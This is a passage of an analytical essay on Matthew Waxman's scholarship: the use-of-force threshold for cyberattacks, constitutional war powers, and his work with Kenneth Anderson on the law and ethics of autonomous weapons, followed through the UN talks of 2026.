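Michael Schmitt, another law professor, had proposed weighing several factors, including how severe, immediate and direct the harm is. These factors help distinguish the blackout from sanctions, because the blackout's harm is severe and follows directly from the hack, while the harm from sanctions usually builds up slowly through many people's decisions.

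Waxman called the American approach reasonable but did not say exactly where the line should be. He focused more on why governments would disagree about it. The United States depends heavily on computer networks, so it has reason to want destructive attacks prohibited. It is also very good at breaking into other countries' networks, and an effects test would generally not cover spying. Countries with other strengths and weaknesses will prefer other rules. Attacks are also hard to trace, so a victim may be unable to prove who broke the rule, and a new treaty would have the same problem. He expected no stable international consensus and advised American policymakers to plan for its absence without giving up on negotiating.

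The effects test also leaves a large gap. Banks (2017) objected that the law pays little attention to cyberattacks whose harm is not equivalent to that of physical force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of cyber warfare law by experts NATO invited, covered only attacks that meet the traditional definitions. Waxman saw part of this problem. He wrote that the "nonviolent" harms of cyberattacks could easily be larger than the violent ones, and gave the example of a financial panic after an attack on banks.

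The drawback of lowering the threshold is that states could lawfully answer more cyberattacks with bombs. This matters especially for the United States, which has argued that fairly small attacks can justify self-defense. It once argued unsuccessfully before the International Court of Justice that firing on or mining a single ship could be enough. Other rules, such as those on sovereignty, may prohibit a hack without allowing the victim to go to war over it, so the gap in the Charter is less serious than it first looks. But those rules are also disputed, and a victim still has to identify the attacker.

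Waxman's prediction has held up fairly well. *Use of force*, a collection of national positions from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, includes a 2022 statement by Canada accepting that Article 2(4) applies in cyberspace. But in the same collection, another government still calls attacks with no direct physical effects a grey area.

### War powers and recent work

Much of his other work is about how the US Constitution divides military power between Congress and the president. *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*, an essay Waxman wrote for Hoover, combines this subject with his work on hacking. He argues that American cyberattacks are rarely exercises of war powers, and that lawyers should often analyze them under other powers, such as those over intelligence or foreign affairs. Most such operations fall well below the level of force that has usually prompted debate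 over whether Congress must approve.

He also thinks that scholars have concentrated too much on who can start a war. In *The Power to Threaten War*, he points out that the United States often uses its military strength to threaten enemies or reassure allies, a practice legal scholars had largely ignored. He had studied this use of force in his early work on coercion with Daniel Byman, and now approached it as a question about the president's legal powers. In *What's So Great About the Declare War Clause?*, a book review for Lawfare, Waxman (2018) wrote that critics of presidential power put too much weight on the clause that lets Congress declare war.

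His new book, *Constitutional War Powers: Law & Strategy from the Revolution to Cyberconflict*, develops the same criticism across all of American history. Cambridge University Press scheduled it for November 2026, with a free online edition. According to the publisher's summary on Wildy's page for the book, the book examines who has the power to prepare for war, deter it, conduct it, choose its aims and end it. Its chapters run from the Revolutionary War through nuclear weapons and covert action to terrorism and possible future conflicts. None of the chapter titles mentions AI.

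In 2025 he also took part in two shorter pieces for the Council on Foreign Relations about disputes over President Trump's use of executive power. In April he and Phil McCausland discussed whether courts could undo the deportation of Kilmar Ábrego García, whom the government had sent to El Salvador despite a court order forbidding it. In June he and the military historian Peter Mansoor discussed the law and precedents behind Trump's military response to protests.

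## How he came to write on autonomous weapons, and what he argued

Waxman wrote his first paper on autonomous weapons through the Hoover task force, with fellow member Kenneth Anderson. They presented *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* there and posted a draft in April 2012. Anderson and Waxman (2012) began with the drones that American crews were already flying by remote control. They expected the disputes over drones to return once weapons began choosing their own targets, and they wanted the United States to help set the standards before opinion abroad hardened.

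Neither man says in these papers why he took up the subject, but one footnote in the draft cites Waxman's 2000 RAND study on whether armies must use their most precise weapons.

The subject became a public dispute in November 2012, when two documents appeared within days of each other. The first was Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". It also requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The second was *Losing Humanity*, a report in which Human Rights Watch called for a treaty banning the development and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies widely fielded them.

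In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an Opinio Juris blog post announcing the pair's second paper, Anderson wrote that the first paper was mainly about how the Pentagon should make policy and review weapons, because Human Rights Watch had not yet started its campaign. The second, he wrote, answered the case for a ban more directly. But the April 2012 draft had already called plans for a treaty "misguided", in response to smaller advocacy groups. The two men therefore held their position before either the directive or the Human Rights Watch report came out.

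Anderson and Waxman made their fullest case in their second paper, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay of about 12,000 words for general readers that Hoover published in spring 2013. That October they made the argument more briefly in The New Republic, in *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, which calls a preemptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous". In 2014 they wrote a more technical article with Daniel Reisner, an Israeli lawyer. Their last joint paper was the handbook chapter *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), most of which they had drafted in 2015.

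### From human approval to firing alone

The Hoover essay starts from a forecast that armies will automate weapons one function at a time. Some weapons were already close to autonomous in 2013. Defensive systems on American warships, monitored by sailors, could target incoming missiles automatically because people react too slowly to stop several fast missiles at once.

The essay's main example is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town where snipers may be hiding. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a human operator, who decides whether to shoot. In the next version the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. After that it selects targets and fires on its own, and requests permission only when it estimates that civilian harm will exceed a certain level. The army has a practical reason for each change. For instance, an enemy can jam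 or hack the link between the robot and its operator, so a robot that does not need the link is harder to disable.

The veto stage shows why it is hard to say when a weapon becomes autonomous. An operator with thirty seconds and a clear picture can stop an attack, but his veto over the same machine is a formality if he has half a second or is watching forty robots. Anderson and Waxman acknowledge the danger that a system its makers consider merely automated may turn out to be autonomous in practice.

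### The legal test

Their central legal claim is that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but has long reviewed its weapons similarly. In the 1990s Pentagon lawyers rejected lasers designed to blind people.

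An Article 36 review starts with the weapon itself. A weapon is unlawful if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can aim it at a specific target. This rule is in Article 51(4) of the protocol (the Hoover essay cites "Article 54(b)(4)", an error that is not in the 2012 draft). A weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, such as a warhead full of glass that X-rays cannot detect, is also unlawful. The 2017 chapter adds weapons whose effects nobody can control, such as a virus. A machine that picks its own targets does not automatically fail any of these tests.

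The review then covers how an army will use the weapon. Distinction and proportionality apply to every attack, so the same system can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. A weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean will rarely come near a civilian. A weapon used in a crowded city would have to tell fighters from residents and weigh expected harm to the residents against military gain. Anderson and Waxman admitted that engineers were "a long way off" from software that could do this.

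They thought states could avoid the problem for now with a simple rule. The weapon would not fire, or would have to refer the decision to a human, if it identified any person within a set distance of the target. This rule would be stricter than the law requires, so the weapon's makers would not need to program it to judge proportionality.

The rule would work for shooting down missiles or drones, but it does not fit the essay's scout robot. A sniper is a person, so the robot would have to ask permission every time it found one. In the 2017 chapter, the weapon instead does not fire if it detects any *civilian*. This would let the robot shoot the sniper, but only if it could tell him from a civilian, which is the difficult judgment that the simple rule was supposed to avoid. Both versions also depend on sensors that can find people behind walls. The rule therefore supports the claim that some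 autonomous weapons can be lawful now, but only for a narrow group that mostly attack other machines.

Human Rights Watch went further and argued that fully autonomous weapons appeared unable to comply with existing law at all. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who campaigns for a ban, argued instead that the treaties tacitly assume a human will make targeting decisions. Anderson called this reading thoughtful but was not persuaded. Asaro's reading has some support in the protocol, which places its duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has also decided on an attack, so the wording does not clearly require a human to choose each target.

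### Four objections

Many supporters of a ban believe machines will never be able to follow the law, partly because they lack compassion. Anderson and Waxman replied that nobody had a basis for such a sweeping prediction. They added that human soldiers kill civilians out of fear, panic and revenge, and that a machine might one day do better. A critic could accept all this and still say states should prohibit the weapons until somebody shows they work.

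In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar proposal, asking states to adopt national moratoria. In their Lawfare reply, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Anderson and Waxman wrote that it would also be hard to specify which weapons a moratorium covered, and that the states with the most invested in them would be unlikely to join. These are good reasons to doubt that a moratorium would work, but they do not show that the weapons are safe to use. Article 36 review is meant to establish that, although each state judges its own weapons.

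A second group of critics would object even if the machines performed perfectly. The ethicist Wendell Wallach argues that only a being with a conscience should decide to kill someone. Anderson and Waxman found this hard to answer, because people either accept the principle or do not. They thought the moral question was how well the attacker behaves, whether it is a person or a machine. They also expected people who had come to trust driverless cars and robot surgeons to want similar technology in weapons. In the 2017 chapter they accepted that being killed on a machine's decision may diminish a person's dignity, but said this concern must at some point give way if the machine kills fewer people.

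The comparison with cars is weak. Driverless cars are meant to avoid killing people, while weapons are often meant to kill, so a good safety record on the road is little evidence that machines should decide to kill. The argument about saving lives is stronger. If a human-led attack would kill ten civilians and a machine-led one would kill two, anyone who rules out the machine on principle has to accept eight more deaths. Critics can fairly respond that nobody has shown that this is the actual choice.

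The third objection is about accountability. If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime for a soldier, it is unclear whom a court could punish. The soldier may not understand the software, the programmer did not order the attack, and the commander could not know exactly what the machine would do. Anderson and Waxman answered that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the law of armed conflict, and that the law works mainly by holding each side responsible as a whole, including for how it plans operations and reviews weapons. They also thought that writing targeting choices into code might open those choices to closer scrutiny.

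Their own first paper contains some of the best evidence for the critics. The British defense ministry had said that legal responsibility would remain with the last person to authorize an action. In a footnote, Anderson and Waxman doubted that this would work with fast and opaque systems. Courts might excuse anyone who relied on the design, or they might adopt a strict liability rule so harsh that nobody would apply it. If individual liability fails, the system depends on states punishing or correcting themselves, or on pressure from other states, which a powerful state can often resist.

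The last objection is that safer and more precise weapons will make leaders readier to go to war. Anderson and Waxman considered this morally confused, because giving up a weapon that protects soldiers and civilians would hold those people hostage to restrain their leaders. They pointed out that people had said the same about drones and high-altitude bombing, that many other things determine how often states fight, and that force is sometimes needed to stop atrocities.

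The hostage argument covers only the people in one war, not those in wars that would not otherwise happen. If a new weapon halves the deaths in each conflict but makes conflicts three times as common, total deaths rise by half. Nobody knows whether autonomous weapons would have such an effect, so the objection is not a strong reason for a ban, but it is not a moral mistake either. It is not among the three main arguments for a ban in the 2017 chapter.

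### Treaty or national standards

Anderson and Waxman gave several reasons to think a treaty would not help, even if one accepted all four objections. The states most likely to build autonomous weapons were the least likely to join. Those that did join would struggle to agree on what the treaty banned, since human control would fade gradually. Cheating would be easy, because much of the technology also has civilian uses. A ban on development would also prevent anyone from finding out whether autonomous weapons could eventually spare civilians. In The New Republic they added that a ban on research could leave law-abiding states without defenses against countries that ignored it.

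They knew some weapons bans had succeeded. The ban on poison gas has held up fairly well, and many people consider the 1997 landmine treaty a success, though attempts to outlaw submarines failed. They thought the conventions on chemical and biological weapons worked largely because everyone agreed on what the prohibited weapon was.

They wanted the United States to develop its own standards instead and then work toward common ones with its allies. Lawyers would join engineers at the research stage, before the main design choices became too expensive to change. The government would publish its legal principles and review procedures, and share with allies the test results it could not make public. International experts might write guidance like the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare, and the standards might eventually become the basis for export controls. The essay repeatedly warns that this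 would require the Pentagon to resist its habit of secrecy.

This plan also faces the problem of definition. Directive 3000.09 applies special requirements to autonomous weapons, so officials have to decide which weapons those are, just as treaty negotiators would. A legal rule can work even if its terms are vague. Proportionality, one of the foundations of Anderson and Waxman's approach, has no exact threshold. But a treaty has the added disadvantage that its parties must agree on the wording and are slow to change it, while a government can rewrite its own directive.

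Anderson and Waxman's argument about participation also counts against standards written by Washington, because a government that would refuse to sign a treaty, or would cheat on one, has little reason to follow them. They hoped that shared expectations would at least make it more politically damaging to build or sell unlawful weapons, but a treaty would do that too, perhaps more effectively.

By 2017 they were somewhat more open to a treaty. They wrote in the chapter that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", after a long period in which states informally compare their practices. They still opposed early negotiations, which they thought would lock governments into rigid positions.

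They were also wary of "meaningful human control", a standard that many participants in the UN talks had begun to favor, because the United States could say that its weapons already met it while campaigners could say that no autonomous weapon ever would. Their deeper objection was that the law of armed conflict judges weapons by their effects and should not prefer a human to a machine in advance. Anderson (2016), in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, wrote more bluntly that the standard either repeats existing law or conflicts with it. But the Pentagon's directive also requires human judgment, so even the American policy they favored is not neutral between people and machines.

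### The argument and events up to late 2026

Their prediction about diplomacy has held up well. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a binding treaty by 2026, according to *Mitt Regan Autonomous Deadly Weapons*. *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches* (de Silva de Alwis, 2026) reports that 156 countries supported a resolution on the subject in a UN General Assembly committee on November 6, 2025.

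The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. The parties agreed instead to keep talking until 2028 about an instrument that may not be binding.

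This is roughly what Anderson and Waxman expected, since the states with major weapons programs would not accept a ban. It is weaker evidence that a treaty is a bad idea, because the United States was among the states that resisted, as the two had recommended, and under a consensus rule a few governments can block the rest. Supporters could still write a treaty among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did, but it would not bind the countries that worry them most.

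The Pentagon has kept its general approach. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes a definition that is almost identical to the 2012 one but omits the word "human" before "operator". According to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), people still disagree about which weapons it covers. Anderson and Waxman predicted that a treaty would face this difficulty, and the national policy they preferred now faces it too.

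Evidence about the weapons themselves is thinner. In July 2026 the Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks drones and other aerial threats and automatically aims guns at them. JURIST mentions it as an example of autonomous hardware, but a system that aims automatically may still wait for a person to fire. Bullfrog fits the Hoover essay's expectation that early systems would mostly attack other machines. In Geneva, more than 100 countries cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026). "AI-powered" can describe software that only suggests a target, so this does not establish how many weapons choose and attack targets alone. It also does not establish whether they harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, so the essay's humanitarian promise remains unproven.

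National standards also depend on a government that wants to restrain itself and explain how it does so. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted a new autonomous warfare command to Congress. A human rights expert quoted in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026) warned that focusing only on lethality was incompatible with protecting civilians. In November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) listed in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its safeguards for civilians. They thought Congress still needed to ask, which suggests that the Pentagon has not been as open as Anderson and Waxman wanted.

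Waxman appears to have published nothing on autonomous weapons since 2023, so his view of these events is unknown. The 2017 chapter reflects the debate as of 2015, when he and Anderson wrote that no existing weapon could assess, as part of its own targeting decision, whether a person was a civilian.
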